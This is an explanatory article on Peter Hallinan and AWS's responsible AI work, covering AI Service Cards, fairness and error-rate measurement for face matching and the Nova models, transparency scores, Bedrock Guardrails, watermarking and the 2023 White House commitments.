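# Peter Hallinan on responsible AI, fairness and safety at Amazon Web Services

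## Who Peter Hallinan is and what AWS means by responsible AI

Peter Hallinan is Director of Responsible AI at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. AWS uses "responsible AI" to mean designing, developing and using AI in ways that maximise its benefits and minimise its risks. Hallinan leads the group that works out what this means in practice for AWS's products and the companies that build on them. His background is in computer vision, the branch of AI that extracts information from images. Since 2022 he has contributed to a handful of AWS blog posts and talks on fairness, safety and the testing of AI systems.

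### From face recognition to AWS

Hallinan's early research was about faces. When the camera and the face both stay still, pictures differ mostly because of the lighting. In *A Low-Dimensional Representation of Human Faces for Arbitrary Lighting Conditions*, Hallinan (1994) proposed a compact model that could synthesise an image of the face from the lighting and estimate the lighting from an image. Five years later, Hallinan, Gordon and colleagues, including the mathematician David Mumford, published *Two- and Three-Dimensional Patterns of the Face*, a book on the mathematics of face recognition.

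According to TEDAI's *Peter Hallinan*, a speaker page for an AI conference in San Francisco, Hallinan holds three Harvard degrees, including a doctorate, and built computer vision products for blind and low-vision people at Blindsight, a company that Amazon bought. The Org's *Mark Nitzberg* lists Nitzberg as Blindsight's founding chief executive. Nitzberg also led two projects there with about $3.1 million from the US National Eye Institute. Inknowvation's *Sign Finder* describes a camera worn like a pendant that would find signs and read them aloud. The wearer would choose a setting, such as a city street or a supermarket, and hear only the signs that mattered there. Inknowvation's *A Smart Telescope for Low Vision* describes a device that would pick out the likely targets in a scene and magnify them. The grant records do not mention Hallinan, so his part in either device is unclear.

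His AWS biography also lists two volunteer posts, as a consulting professor at Stanford's medical school and as president of the American Chamber of Commerce in Madagascar. In 2022 the biography said he led "initiatives" in responsible AI, and by 2025 he was a director leading an organisation. Others at Amazon also speak publicly about responsible AI. Tech Brew's *How AWS helps companies manage AI responsibly* (2023) profiled Diya Wynn, who led the AWS practice that advises customers, and the University of Washington's *Building trust into AI* quotes Rahul Gupta, the responsible AI lead in Amazon's separate Artificial General Intelligence organisation.

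### The public record

Five blog posts and two talks make up most of what Hallinan has said in public about responsible AI:

- November 2022: *Introducing AWS AI Service Cards*, an AWS post with Vasi Philomin, then a vice president in the AWS AI team. It launched a series of public documents on the intended uses and limits of individual AWS services.
- July 2023: *Amazon Web Services Reaffirms its Commitment to Responsible Generative AI*, the only post Hallinan signed alone. It came out a week after Amazon signed voluntary AI commitments at the White House.
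- November 2023: *Announcing new tools and capabilities to enable responsible AI innovation*, again with Philomin, timed for re:Invent, AWS's annual conference.
- re:Invent 2023: a talk with Michael Kearns, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who also works for Amazon. AWS's summary lists fairness, privacy and safety in large language models among its topics.
- December 2024: AWS's *Advancing AI trust with new responsible AI tools, capabilities, and resources* (2024), with Baskar Sridharan, an AWS vice president. AWS lists this post under Sridharan; the evidence for Hallinan's hand in it is DevX's *AWS introduces new responsible AI tools*, which attributes its views to both men.
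- November 2025: *Announcing the AWS Well-Architected Responsible AI Lens*, an AWS post with Rachna Chadha, a technologist at the company. The Lens is a set of questions and best practices for teams building an AI application.
- re:Invent 2025: a second talk with Kearns, this time on AI agents, meaning systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. The transcript, Kearns and Hallinan's *re:Invent 2025* (2025), is a machine translation, so it is a better guide to the argument than to the wording.

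Anyone who relied on AWS's own author page, *Peter Hallinan*, would find only the two posts from 2023.

Most of this is product marketing. The November 2023 post announces a series of new AWS features and offers customers legal cover against copyright claims. The December 2024 post opens with the argument that responsible AI builds trust and that trust brings revenue, supported by a survey that AWS ran with the consultancy Accenture. Hallinan's is the only name on the July 2023 post, but it is hardly a personal essay, since Amazon ran nearly the same text as company news. The posts are therefore good evidence of the position Hallinan defends for AWS, but weak evidence of what he would say if he worked elsewhere. The 2025 talk gives a better sense of his own views. Although he was still speaking at an AWS event, he spent his half of the session giving reasons and discussing problems for which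 AWS had nothing to sell.

### Who has to test the system

Those reasons start from what AWS sells. ITPro's *AWS re:Invent 2023* (2023) reported that Adam Selipsky, then AWS's chief executive, used the event to divide the generative AI business into three layers: infrastructure for training and running models, tools for building applications, and finished applications. A slightly different division is more useful for responsible AI.

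AWS sells ready-made AI services, such as Amazon Transcribe, which turns speech into text, and Amazon Rekognition, which compares faces. It also sells access, through Amazon Bedrock, to foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data that customers can put to many uses. Some are Amazon's own (Titan, and later Nova) and some come from other companies. For people who build AI systems themselves, AWS sells tools including SageMaker Clarify, which looks for bias, and Bedrock Guardrails, which filters a model's inputs and outputs. In autumn 2026 AWS previewed a Bedrock service for building agents on OpenAI's technology, and Amazon's *2026 AWS re:Invent News Brief* (2026) introduced Ergo, an open-weights model for software engineering.

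In nearly all of these cases, AWS makes a component and a customer builds it into a product that the public encounters, such as a bank's chatbot or an identity check. If the product treats people badly, the fault may lie in the component, in how the customer used it, or in a mismatch between the two.

Hallinan argued in the 2025 talk that this differs from the position of an ordinary software company. Conventional software follows written rules, so the developer can state in English what the program should do, and the buyer can expect it to work out of the box. A statistical model takes its specification from a dataset, and its developer has to guess what inputs will arrive later. AWS cannot check that guess against the prompts customers send to models on Bedrock, because for privacy reasons it does not see them. Customers know their own data, so they must test too. *Responsible AI in Practice*,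 an AWS slide deck (Sephus, 2022), had already observed that buyers of traditional software do not expect to test it.

Hallinan also argues that performance depends on both the system and the evaluation dataset. The same series of model versions may improve steadily on one dataset and decline on another.

Suppose, for example, that speakers with one accent make up 90% of the calls in a developer's test set. A new version of a speech recogniser cuts their error rate from 9% to 6% but raises it for all other speakers from 19% to 26%. The overall error rate falls from 10% to 8%, so the developer releases the new version as an upgrade. A clinic whose patients mostly belong to the second group now has a worse product. The group gap, the difference in performance between demographic groups, has doubled from 10 to 20 percentage points, but the overall error rate does not show this.

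Hallinan's remedy is for each party to keep two "stacks", one for the system and one for evaluating it. The developer tests on the data it expects its customers to have, and each customer tests again on the data it actually has. He conceded that this was not yet standard practice in the industry. In 2022, Philomin and Hallinan had already urged AWS customers to test on their own datasets and to repeat the tests periodically. Amazon Science's *Responsible AI in the wild*, by two of Amazon's academic scholars, raises the same problem, listing unforeseen variation in the "last mile" of delivery among the lessons of working at AWS.

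All this is convenient for a company that sells components, since it moves part of the work, and perhaps part of the blame, to the buyer. The reasoning is sound but incomplete. Few customers would want AWS to read their prompts, and no test set can represent every clinic and call centre. But customers also lack information that AWS has. They know only what it chooses to publish about how it trained its own models and how they did in internal tests.

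Hallinan said that a released model has some level of fairness, privacy and safety whether or not its developer made a decision about them, and that customers can measure the developer on properties it never considered. He wants those decisions to be explicit, though he thinks a developer may postpone one if it says so.

The harder problem is the amount of work that evaluation takes. In November 2023 Hallinan and Philomin themselves wrote that evaluating models takes days of preparation and "deep expertise in data science", and that the work starts again with every new use case. They offered an AWS product that does much of this work. A small firm with no data scientists may buy the product or skip the tests, and the people harmed by the model's errors often have no contract with the firm or AWS.

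### From six dimensions to ten

AWS divides responsible AI into "dimensions", which are properties such as fairness, safety and transparency that a team should consider for any system. The list has changed twice since 2022. The longest version is in AWS's *Responsible AI Lens* (2025), and the table compares it with the two earlier ones.

| Dimension in the Lens, 2025 | Meaning in the Lens | November 2023 | November 2022 |
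|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Considering effects on different groups of stakeholders | Fairness | Fairness and bias |
| Explainability | Having ways to understand how the system behaves | Explainability | Explainability |
| Privacy | Obtaining, using and managing data appropriately | Privacy and security | Privacy and security |
| Security | Protecting data and models from theft and hostile inputs | Privacy and security | Privacy and security |
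| Robustness | Correct outputs for expected and unexpected inputs | Veracity and robustness | Robustness |
| Veracity | Factually correct outputs | Veracity and robustness | Absent |
| Safety | Blocking harmful outputs and misuse | Safety | Absent |
| Controllability | Having ways to monitor and steer the system | Controllability | Absent |
| Transparency | Letting stakeholders make informed choices about the system | Transparency | Transparency |
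| Governance | Building best practice into the AI supply chain, providers and deployers included | Governance | Governance |

The six dimensions of responsible AI that AWS listed in 2022 suited its products at the time. The first three Service Cards covered face matching, identity document reading and speech transcription, which are narrow tasks with right answers. A face matcher can make errors, and more of them for one group than another, but it cannot generate insults or false biographies. The list did not include safety or veracity, but this mattered little for such services.

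That fit ended within a year because of generative AI, which composes new text and images. In July 2023 Hallinan used a makeshift list of six concerns for the new models: accuracy, fairness, intellectual property, appropriate use, toxicity and privacy. By November, eight dimensions covered most of them. Accuracy became veracity because language models tend to state falsehoods fluently. Toxicity and much of appropriate use became part of safety.

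Controllability was the more novel addition. A general-purpose model will respond on almost any topic, so the business that deploys it needs a way to restrict it to its intended task. The November post gives the example of a banking application set up to avoid investment advice. AWS never made intellectual property a dimension, but dealt with it by contract, promising to defend customers against copyright claims over the output of certain Amazon services.

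AWS's list grew from eight items to ten only because AWS split two pairs, privacy and security, and veracity and robustness. AWS has said only that it updates the list as AI evolves, but it probably separated them because one can fail without the other. One of the Lens's examples is an application that writes descriptions of flats for sale from public and private data. If a past occupant's details appear in the advertisement, privacy has failed even though nobody broke in, and better security would not have helped. Similarly, a model that gives the same false answer however a user phrases the question is robust in one sense but still wrong. Such distinctions matter more when an application combines models, retrieved documents and outside tools, since each part can fail differently and may need its own test.

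AWS has not settled on the new count. InfoQ (2025) reported ten dimensions when the Lens appeared. At re:Invent 2025, where Hallinan presented the Lens, his colleague Mike Diamond was still teaching a framework of eight (Diamond and Baker, *AWS re:Invent 2025*, 2025). AWS's main page on the subject, *Responsible AI*, also keeps the pairs together. AWS describes the dimensions there as technical properties inherent in every AI system, which is true of robustness but odd for governance, since governance is something people do.

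The rewritten definitions probably matter more than the number. In 2022 security meant protecting data from theft and exposure, and by 2025 it also meant protecting the model from theft and attack. Governance used to cover practices "within an organization" and now includes providers and deployers, so the division of labour that Hallinan defends has become part of the definition. Fairness once concerned a system's users and now concerns stakeholders, who can include a person whose face is in a database but who has never used the service. The same revision changed the wording from how a system affects these groups to "considering" the effects, which is a looser demand. No version limits how large a gap between groups may be or names the groups that a developer must compare.

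## AI Service Cards: what they disclose and what they leave out

AWS's definition of fairness sets no limit on how much performance can differ between groups, so anyone who wants to know how well a service works for a particular group has to look at its AI Service Card. AWS launched the first three cards on 30 November 2022, for matching faces (Amazon Rekognition), reading identity documents (Textract AnalyzeID) and transcribing US English (Transcribe).

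Each card has four parts: basic concepts, intended uses and limitations, design, and deployment. The design part contains whatever test results AWS chooses to publish. In the launch post on the AWS blog, Philomin and Hallinan described those results as only a starting point for customers' own tests. As an example of a limitation, they said that Transcribe handles general vocabulary, so a company transcribing a neuroscience conference should add the scientific terms itself.

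*Transparency for AI as a Service* (DeepLearning.AI) traces AI Service Cards to the "model cards" that Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and other researchers introduced in 2018. A model card describes one trained model. *Service Cards and ML Governance with Michael Kearns* (Charrington, 2023) presents the AWS version as a model card for a whole system. AnalyzeID, for instance, uses one model to find the text on a driving licence and another to work out which piece of text is the surname. Customers see only the combined output, so AWS tests that output. Hallinan is named on the launch post, but AWS publishes the cards and their results unsigned.

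### The Rekognition dispute

Face matching was a sensitive subject for one of the first cards. In 2019, research by Joy Buolamwini found that Rekognition performed poorly at identifying the gender of people with darker skin. AWS called the work "misleading" in a reply reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Thoughts on recent research paper and associated article on Amazon Rekognition*. AWS mainly objected that the study had tested facial analysis, which guesses attributes such as gender from a single face, rather than facial recognition, which compares faces.

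Biometric Update's *Amazon finds zero false positives in Rekognition testing* reports Amazon's complaint that the study used an old version of the software and did not state its confidence threshold, the score above which a user accepts a result. It also reports that Amazon's own test on 12,000 images of people from six ethnicities found no significant difference in how accurately the software classified gender. AWS recommended a threshold of at least 99% for police work, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon recommends 99 or higher confidence match when using facial recognition*.

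Analysis and recognition are different tasks, and software can be bad at guessing gender and still be good at telling whether two photographs show the same person. But Amazon had answered an outside test with an internal one, which was unlikely to persuade anyone who already distrusted the company. The card did not settle the matter either, because it covers only face matching, and the study criticised gender classification.

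Amazon suspended police use of its facial recognition software in 2020, after the murder of George Floyd, and extended the ban indefinitely the next year, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon rolling out ‘AI Service Cards’ for transparency on facial recognition limitations*. The current card describes the moratorium more narrowly, as applying to face matching in criminal investigations. Executives have maintained that Amazon kept its word, though a headline on Biometric Update's *Amazon Rekognition* news page adds that "docs differ".

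This history influenced reactions to the cards. Svetlana Sicular, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told VentureBeat that Amazon had once "denied responsible AI" and fallen behind Microsoft and Google. She thought it was now catching up because it would not be competitive without transparency, and she called the cards "very good first steps". Krishnaram Kenthapadi, chief scientist at Fiddler AI, which makes tools for monitoring AI systems, also approved of them.

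Dastin and Dave (2022) were less enthusiastic in *Amazon to warn customers on limitations of its AI*. They pointed out that IBM had published similar documents years earlier and that Google had disclosed more about some of its training datasets. Kearns told them that the cards followed privacy and fairness audits of Amazon's software, and that regulation was approaching. He considered the commitment to keep publishing cards and to expand them the most important part of the launch. Jessica Newman of the University of California, Berkeley, objected that the public should not have to depend on "the goodwill of companies" for basic details of influential systems.

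AWS has kept its commitment to add more cards. In December 2024 it announced cards for its Nova models, which generate text, images and video, and for two Titan models (AWS, 2024). It is harder to judge how well AWS maintains existing cards. In mid-2026 the AnalyzeID card still applied to the release of 7 November 2022, although AWS had revised the glossary at the end.

### Reading the face matching card

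Rekognition finds the face in each of two images, crops and straightens it, and converts it into a list of numbers called a face vector. It compares the vectors and returns a similarity score from 0 to 100. In the current card, which covers the release of 30 October 2024, AWS calls a pair of images a true match if both show the same person and a true non-match if they do not. The customer, not Rekognition, decides whether a pair matches, often by setting a similarity threshold and treating every pair that scores above it as a match.

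The customer can then make two kinds of error. A false match treats two different people as the same person, so a stranger may get into someone's account. A false non-match fails to recognize the same person in two pictures and locks the owner out. Raising the threshold makes false matches rarer but false non-matches more common, so no setting suits every purpose. AWS gives the example of a threshold of 95 for identity checks and 80 for finding relatives in holiday videos, where people have less reason to cheat and pictures of the same person vary more.

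AWS calls much of that variety "confounding variation", meaning anything that changes the image without changing the person. Its list starts with lighting, the subject of Hallinan's 1994 paper, and continues with head pose, camera focus, resolution, obstructions, facial expression, and changes to the skin such as make-up or sunburn. Confounding variation can also make different people look alike, as when two people who differ only in the shape of their eyes wear the same sunglasses. AWS compares an application that unlocks a phone from a sharp, well-lit selfie with one that opens a building from a dim, blurry doorway picture. The two applications probably have different error rates even though they use the same software.

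Readers need separate results for each group to judge fairness, because the smaller the group, the less an overall average reveals about it. Suppose a service is 99% accurate for 90% of its users and 89% accurate for the other 10%. Its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 89% = 98%, which hides a gap of ten percentage points between the groups. If 1,000 people each used it once, the 900 in the larger group would experience 9 errors and the 100 in the smaller group would experience 11.

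AWS avoids this problem in the face matching card by publishing the result for the worst-performing group. iBeta, an outside laboratory accredited by the US standards agency NIST, ran the test and divided its images into six groups by skin tone and gender. At a threshold of 95, the lowest true match rate for any group was 99.97185% and the lowest true non-match rate was 99.99988%. This means no group had more than about 28 false non-matches per 100,000 pairs of the same person, or about 1.2 false matches per million pairs of different people. Since no group can score above 100%, the gap between any two groups was less than 0.03 percentage points.

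These results are excellent, but the test was easy. It used high-quality images with good lighting, no blur and nothing covering the face, which resemble the phone application much more than the doorway. AWS does not give the date of the test or the number of images, or publish the six separate results. Even with a gap of 0.03 points, one group's false non-match rate could be ten times another's if the lower rate is close to zero.

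Small error rates matter when the collection of faces is large. AWS notes that customers may search for a face among millions. At 1.2 false matches per million comparisons, a search of a million faces for someone who is not there would return about one false match on average. AWS warns that larger collections need more care and advises human review, where appropriate, for decisions that affect a person's rights or access to essential services.

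The choice of groups also affects which gaps in accuracy a card reveals. AWS's *Amazon Textract AnalyzeID* measures accuracy by the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of extracted fields that are correct) and recall (the share of correct fields that the service extracts). On an internal set of driving licences from 50 states, the lowest score for any demographic group was 99%, with groups defined by age, veteran status and length of surname, but the lowest score for any state was 95%. AWS also discloses that it did not train the service on documents from US territories such as Puerto Rico, so a bank that relies on it needs another way to enrol people who carry them.

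### The same format for a language model

Nova 2 Lite is an Amazon foundation model that takes text, images and video as input and produces text. Its AWS service card, *Amazon Nova 2 Lite*, covers the release of 2 December 2025. The card has much the same structure as the older ones, but its evidence is rather different.

| Subject | Face matching card | Nova 2 Lite card |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Lowest true match and true non-match rates across six groups | Described, with no score |
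| Fairness | The same results, by skin tone and gender | Safe responses to 95.8% of about 1,400 prompts that invite bias |
| Safety | No separate entry | Safe responses to over 98% of about 6,400 harmful prompts and over 95% of about 8,500 toxic prompts |
| Robustness | Described, with no score | Scoring method described, with no score |
| Training data | Large datasets covering many individuals | General categories of source |
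| Origin of the published figures | An outside laboratory | Tests on AWS's own private datasets |

The fairness figures for face matching measure how well the service works for different groups, while the figure for Nova measures how often the model avoids a biased answer when someone tries to provoke one. Nova failed on roughly 59 of the 1,400 prompts. A model could decline every request for a racist joke and still give worse answers to people who write in a particular dialect. AWS says it wants Nova to work well for a diverse set of customers, but the Nova card contains no results by group.

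AWS publishes how often the model responds safely to harmful prompts, but not how often it wrongly refuses harmless ones, although it tests the model on both. A model that refused every request would score 100% on the published measure but be useless. AWS published both error rates for face matching, which involves the same trade-off.

AWS gives other results only in words, without scores. On veracity, it writes that its Nova models "perform well, given the intrinsic limitations" of the technology, which is not much help to a buyer. For robustness, AWS rewords each prompt in small ways that keep its meaning and counts the model as correct only if it gets every version right. This is a demanding test, but AWS does not give the score. On chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, AWS reports "no indications" that the model makes dangerous information easier to obtain than it already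 is through searches, articles and paid experts.

In the short section on training data, AWS lists licensed and proprietary data, open-source datasets, and publicly available data "where appropriate", but does not name any of the sources or give their sizes.

The card is more useful on limitations. Nova 2 Lite supports over 200 languages, but AWS intends its guardrails for only 15 of them. Polish is not one of the 15, which a company with Polish-speaking customers would need to know. AWS also discloses that customers cannot read the model's step-by-step reasoning in extended thinking mode, and advises those who need it for debugging or auditing to plan accordingly.

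### What outsiders can check

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the latest edition of an index that Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) helps to run. It scores 13 AI companies on how much they disclose, using 100 indicators worth one point each. Amazon scored 39, which put it sixth, slightly below the average of 40.69. It had scored 12 in 2023, the lowest result in the index's history, and 41 in 2024. The comparison between years is rough because only nine indicators stayed the same in 2025.

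Amazon earned every point for helping customers reduce risks in their own applications, but none for disclosing the properties of its training data, such as size and mix of languages, or basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture. The three highest scorers, IBM (95), Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66), also sell mainly to businesses, so commercial secrecy may not explain these omissions.

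Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report* gives detailed scores for Nova Premier, an earlier model. When asked for the size of the training data, Amazon replied with the length of the prompts its models accept. It had released the prompts for most of its capability tests but none for its risk tests. It named the outside firms that had evaluated the model, including METR and Deloitte, but did not disclose the terms on which they worked. Researchers who report flaws through Amazon's bug bounty programme must agree not to share their findings with anyone else.

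Amazon also lost a point because it published no figures on fairness, robustness or privacy for Nova Premier. The Nova 2 Lite card does include a fairness figure. AWS reported safe responses to over 98% of 6,400 harmful prompts for Nova 2 Lite, compared with over 90% of 2,400 for Nova Premier. As Hallinan himself argues, performance depends on the evaluation dataset as well as the system, so nobody outside Amazon can tell whether the newer model is safer or the newer prompts are easier.

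The index measures disclosure, so a high score would not prove good conduct. Amazon, for example, gained one of its points by stating that it does not coordinate evaluations with any government body.

Amazon has since disclosed more about its training data in a separate summary, which the EU's AI Act requires from developers of general-purpose models. The card for Nova 2 Lite now leads to this summary. AI Accountability Lab's *Nova 2 Lite* (2026) assessed it on 4 August 2026, a week after Amazon had last updated it, and gave it a C+ for both transparency (71.93%) and usefulness (62.3%). The assessment found that the summary mostly followed the official template but did not list the large public datasets Amazon had used, and that many descriptions were too general. The section on private data sources received 78% for transparency and full marks for usefulness, while the section on data from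 users received only 45% for transparency.

AWS defends the cards by arguing that customers cannot tell from a published score how a model will perform in their own applications. The Nova card illustrates this with two programs that summarise meetings. One works from an automatic transcript, including its recognition errors, and the other from notes that participants type. The same model will make different mistakes in each, so AWS tells customers to define what counts as a good answer and measure it themselves.

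This is right, but it is a reason for customers to run their own tests, not for AWS to keep the details of its tests private. A customer that knew what was in the 1,400 bias prompts could see whether they were relevant to its business, and would have less to test from scratch. A person whom a doorway camera fails to recognise cannot test the system, and depends on someone else having tested it properly.

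AWS has decent reasons not to publish every prompt, since developers could train their models to pass the test and attackers could study what the filters miss. But it could publish the size and make-up of each dataset, the rate of wrongful refusals and the results by language, or pay an outside laboratory to run the tests, as it did for face matching. Wan and colleagues found that IBM was the only one of the 13 companies to have released what outsiders need to reproduce its risk evaluation.

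## Generative AI in 2023: why fairness and safety became harder to define

AWS can publish error rates by skin tone and gender for face matching because every pair of photographs has a right answer. It is much less clear what fairness would mean when a model is asked to write a short story, which has no right answer. Kearns and Hallinan discussed this problem at re:Invent 2023 in their talk *Responsible AI in the generative era: Science and practice*. AWS's summary of the talk does not separate their contributions, but Kearns had made this argument earlier that year in his essay *Responsible AI in the generative era*.

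### Fair loans and fair stories

Kearns starts with a model that predicts whether a loan applicant will repay. The model makes only one kind of prediction, so the lender can choose a fairness measure that suits it. One option is the false-rejection rate, the share of creditworthy applicants the model wrongly predicts will default. If it rejects 80 of 1,000 creditworthy men and 60 of 500 creditworthy women, the rates are 8% and 12%, a gap of four percentage points.

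The developer can build a limit on that gap into the training. Instead of looking for the model with the fewest errors overall, it looks for the one with the fewest errors among those that satisfy this condition:

|false-rejection rate for men − false-rejection rate for women| ≤ 1 percentage point

An auditor can later estimate the same two rates for the finished model. The developer also understands the training data well, which consist only of past lending decisions.

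In practice, a lender finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them, so its repayment records omit the creditworthy applicants it turned away. If it used to turn away too many women, the records may not show this. A lender could also equalise the rate of false rejections for men and women and still approve very different shares of each. But everyone in the argument knows how to calculate these rates.

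Kearns imagines giving a language model a prompt about a Dr. Hanson who is studying a patient's chart. A tester could count how often the model continues with "he" and "she" and require roughly equal numbers. The tester would then have to do the same for nurses, firefighters, accountants and pilots. Equal numbers would also be wrong if the prompt gave Dr. Hanson a beard or was about a player in the Women's National Basketball Association.

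Tone is even harder to assess. A model might write about women with slightly less enthusiasm than about men, and Kearns thought the tools of 2023 were too coarse to measure such a difference. Language models can now grade tone, which makes the difference easier to measure, but someone still has to decide how much is acceptable and in which kinds of text.

Privacy, toxicity and accuracy are similarly hard to define. A language model might reproduce someone's code with the variable names changed, which is copying even though no line matches the original. An insult may be legitimate in a clearly labelled quotation. Made-up details are fine in a fairy tale but not in a bibliography, and when users asked the models of the time for papers by Kearns, the models made up plausible titles.

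### Narrow uses and general models

AWS's summary of the talk recommends defining use cases narrowly, taking a risk-based approach and involving stakeholders. This was standard company advice by then. In a slide deck from that autumn, AWS (2023) recommended defining use cases, "the more specific & narrow, the better". Kearns thought specialisation might prove the best defence against the problems of generative AI.

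One of his examples is a company that uses a language model as a simulated focus group. The company describes imaginary customers to the model by age, gender and location, then asks which of two products they would prefer. It would want to remove anything remotely toxic, but it might keep the model's associations between gender and taste, which are valuable to a marketer. A bank that used the same model to assess loans would want those associations removed. No single version of the model suits both companies, but each can write a sensible test. Kearns suggests testing the model for fairness in the particular application, much as the bank would test a narrow predictive model.

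The rest of the advice also depends on knowing how a model will be used. A bank can work out that wrongly refusing a loan matters more than running a clumsy advertisement, and it can consult loan applicants. But when a model has no fixed purpose, almost everyone has a stake in it.

So the advice is useful to the bank but much less useful to the model's developer, who has to choose the training data and decide what the model should refuse before most customers have thought of their applications. Even a narrow service ends up being used in conditions nobody planned for. In Amazon Science's example, a hospital floor installs imaging equipment that hums at an unusual frequency. A transcription service might then make more errors there, and the increase might be larger for some accents than for others. A model that writes, programs and interprets images will be used in many more unplanned conditions.

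Open weights make this worse. People can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, where AWS cannot see how they use it or require a filter. *AWS unveils Ergo, its US-made, open-weight AI model* (Moore, 2026) covered one such release in December 2026. Amazon also intends to keep building models. *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet* (Herrera, 2026) reported that the company still wants to be more than an infrastructure provider.

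Testing one application at a time can also miss faults that many applications share. Suppose thousands of companies use a model that is slightly less helpful to people with certain names. Each company may find the difference too small to bother with, while the same person encounters it at the bank, the clinic and the job centre. The model's developer is much better placed than any of its customers to look for such faults.

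### Hallinan's six concerns

In the July 2023 post, Hallinan admitted that AWS did not have all the answers. He gave examples for most of his six concerns. The last column of the table adds a legitimate use that would need a different rule.

| Concern | Hallinan's example | A use that needs a different rule |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Whether a summary matches its source, or a biography is correct | Writing fiction |
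| Fairness | Whether outputs treat demographic groups similarly | Studying how tastes differ between groups |
| Intellectual property | None, beyond a mention of copyright | A publisher quoting its own books at length |
| Appropriate use | Filtering out requests for legal advice or medical diagnoses | A drafting tool for lawyers |
| Toxicity | Hate speech, profanity and insults | Training moderators to recognise abuse |
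| Privacy | Protecting personal information and customers' prompts | A clinic summarising its own patients' records |

He describes fairness without defining "similarly", the part Kearns found hard. That omission is forgivable in a short company statement, but a developer could not test a model against his description.

Hallinan wrote that AWS works on these concerns when it acquires training data, in the model itself, and when it processes a user's prompt and the model's output. Amazon's Titan models, for example, were supposed to remove harmful content from the data customers supplied for customisation, reject inappropriate prompts and filter their own output.

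Cleaning the training data is the most fundamental fix, but Kearns points out that the developer must identify the offensive phrases in advance and be certain that nobody will ever need them. Changes to the model affect every customer at once, whereas a company can adjust filters for each application. Kearns also thinks it is generally easier to control a model's output than to curate its training data and prompts. But the model behind the filter can still produce harmful text, and whatever the filter misses reaches the user.

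Filters are also a poor remedy for unfairness because they check one answer at a time. A filter may catch an openly racist sentence, but it cannot catch a model that gives women slightly worse career advice than men. Each answer looks fine on its own, and the difference appears only when someone compares thousands of them.

Hallinan's other example was CodeWhisperer, an assistant that suggested code. When necessary, it showed the licence for a suggestion and linked to the open-source project. The programmer then decided whether to use the code and how to credit it. This is a sensible division of labour, since AWS knew where the code came from but not what the programmer wanted it for.

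### The tools of November 2023

Four months later, in the post that Hallinan signed with Philomin, AWS announced tools for some of these problems. Bedrock Guardrails, then in preview, let customers enforce a narrow use by naming topics to avoid and setting thresholds for hate speech, insults, sexualised language and violence.

This mainly addresses toxicity and inappropriate use. The customer still has to choose the topics and how strictly to filter them. A bank that forbids investment advice must decide whether its chatbot may explain what a bond is. A filter that is too loose lets through advice the bank never meant to give, and one that is too strict blocks answers to ordinary questions.

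AWS has since expanded Guardrails, and now lists filters for images as well as text, filters for sensitive information, and checks on whether an answer is grounded in the documents supplied. *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026) introduced central enforcement, which lets an organisation impose one guardrail on every Bedrock model call in all its accounts, while departments can add their own. This helps a large company whose teams might otherwise forget to switch the filters on. The administrator has to configure it correctly, though. AWS warns that a wrong identifier leaves the safeguards unenforced and also stops the models from working.

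The most ambitious addition, Automated Reasoning checks, does not work with central enforcement. These checks use formal logic to test a response against a policy the customer defines. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) acknowledges that the results depend on how well the customer defines the policy. If a shop accepts returns for 30 days but an employee enters 13, the check can prove that a wrong answer follows from the policy. AWS's advertised claim of "provably truthful responses" is therefore too strong. The June 2026 release added ways to find and repair faulty policies with less manual work.

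Model Evaluation on Bedrock, also new in November 2023, helped customers choose between models. In an automatic evaluation, Bedrock scored models on criteria such as accuracy, robustness and toxicity, using the customer's data or public datasets. Customers could have their own staff or reviewers supplied by AWS judge more subjective qualities, such as relevance or whether a reply suited the company's brand.

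This is the November tool that best fits Hallinan's view that customers must test for themselves. Customers don't have to build the testing system, but they still have to find representative data and decide what score is good enough. The post's examples of automatic criteria do not include fairness. A customer that wanted to compare groups would have to design that test itself, which raises the problem of the lender and the storyteller again.

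The third tool was a watermark against disinformation. By default, every picture from the new Titan Image Generator carried an invisible mark that AWS had designed to survive alterations. AWS did not explain the method in the post, but Kearns describes how a watermark for text could work. At each step, the developer secretly divides the possible next words into a green list and a red list, each with about half the probability, and the model chooses only from the green list. A person who does not know the lists has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of writing ten green words in a row, and about a one in a million chance of writing twenty. Rewriting the text would introduce red words and weaken the evidence that the model wrote it.

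A watermark can show that a picture came from a particular generator, but its absence shows very little, since a propagandist can use a different generator. Checking a picture also requires access to a detector.

Amazon has since retired some of its watermarked generators. AWS's *Nova Canvas* describes a later image model with built-in watermarking controls. According to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, Nova Canvas and the video generator Nova Reel reached end of life on 30 September 2026 in the listed regions, where requests to them now fail. The Next Web's *Amazon is winding down most of its Nova AI models* attributes the retirements to a decision to focus on a single frontier model. AWS lists version 2 of the Titan generator among Amazon's models, and the lifecycle table gives no retirement date for it. Images from the retired models will keep circulating, but their watermarks are useful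 only while a working detector exists.

The last measure was the promise to defend customers against copyright claims over a service's output. AWS also promised to pay any judgment or settlement, provided the customer used the service responsibly. The promise covered eight Amazon services, including CodeWhisperer Professional and two Titan text models. It did not cover the Titan Image Generator, which AWS was previewing in the same post, or other companies' models on Bedrock. A separate, standard indemnity covered claims about the services themselves and their training data.

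The indemnity is the only one of the four measures that moves a burden from the customer to AWS, and it gives AWS a financial reason to prevent copying. It does not stop a model from copying, though. It also does not help artists who believe that a model has imitated their work, and it leaves them facing an opponent with more money.

### The White House commitments

The November tools help customers who already know what they are building. The voluntary commitments that Hallinan cited in July apply earlier, when a developer has to decide whether a general model is safe to release. Seven companies, including Amazon, made these commitments that month. They promised measures including internal and external red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Testers don't need to know who a model's customers will be to check whether it helps with biological weapons.

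The July commitments applied only to models more powerful overall than those already on the market, and they listed Titan among the existing models. They therefore did not cover the Titan models that Hallinan used as an example in the same post.

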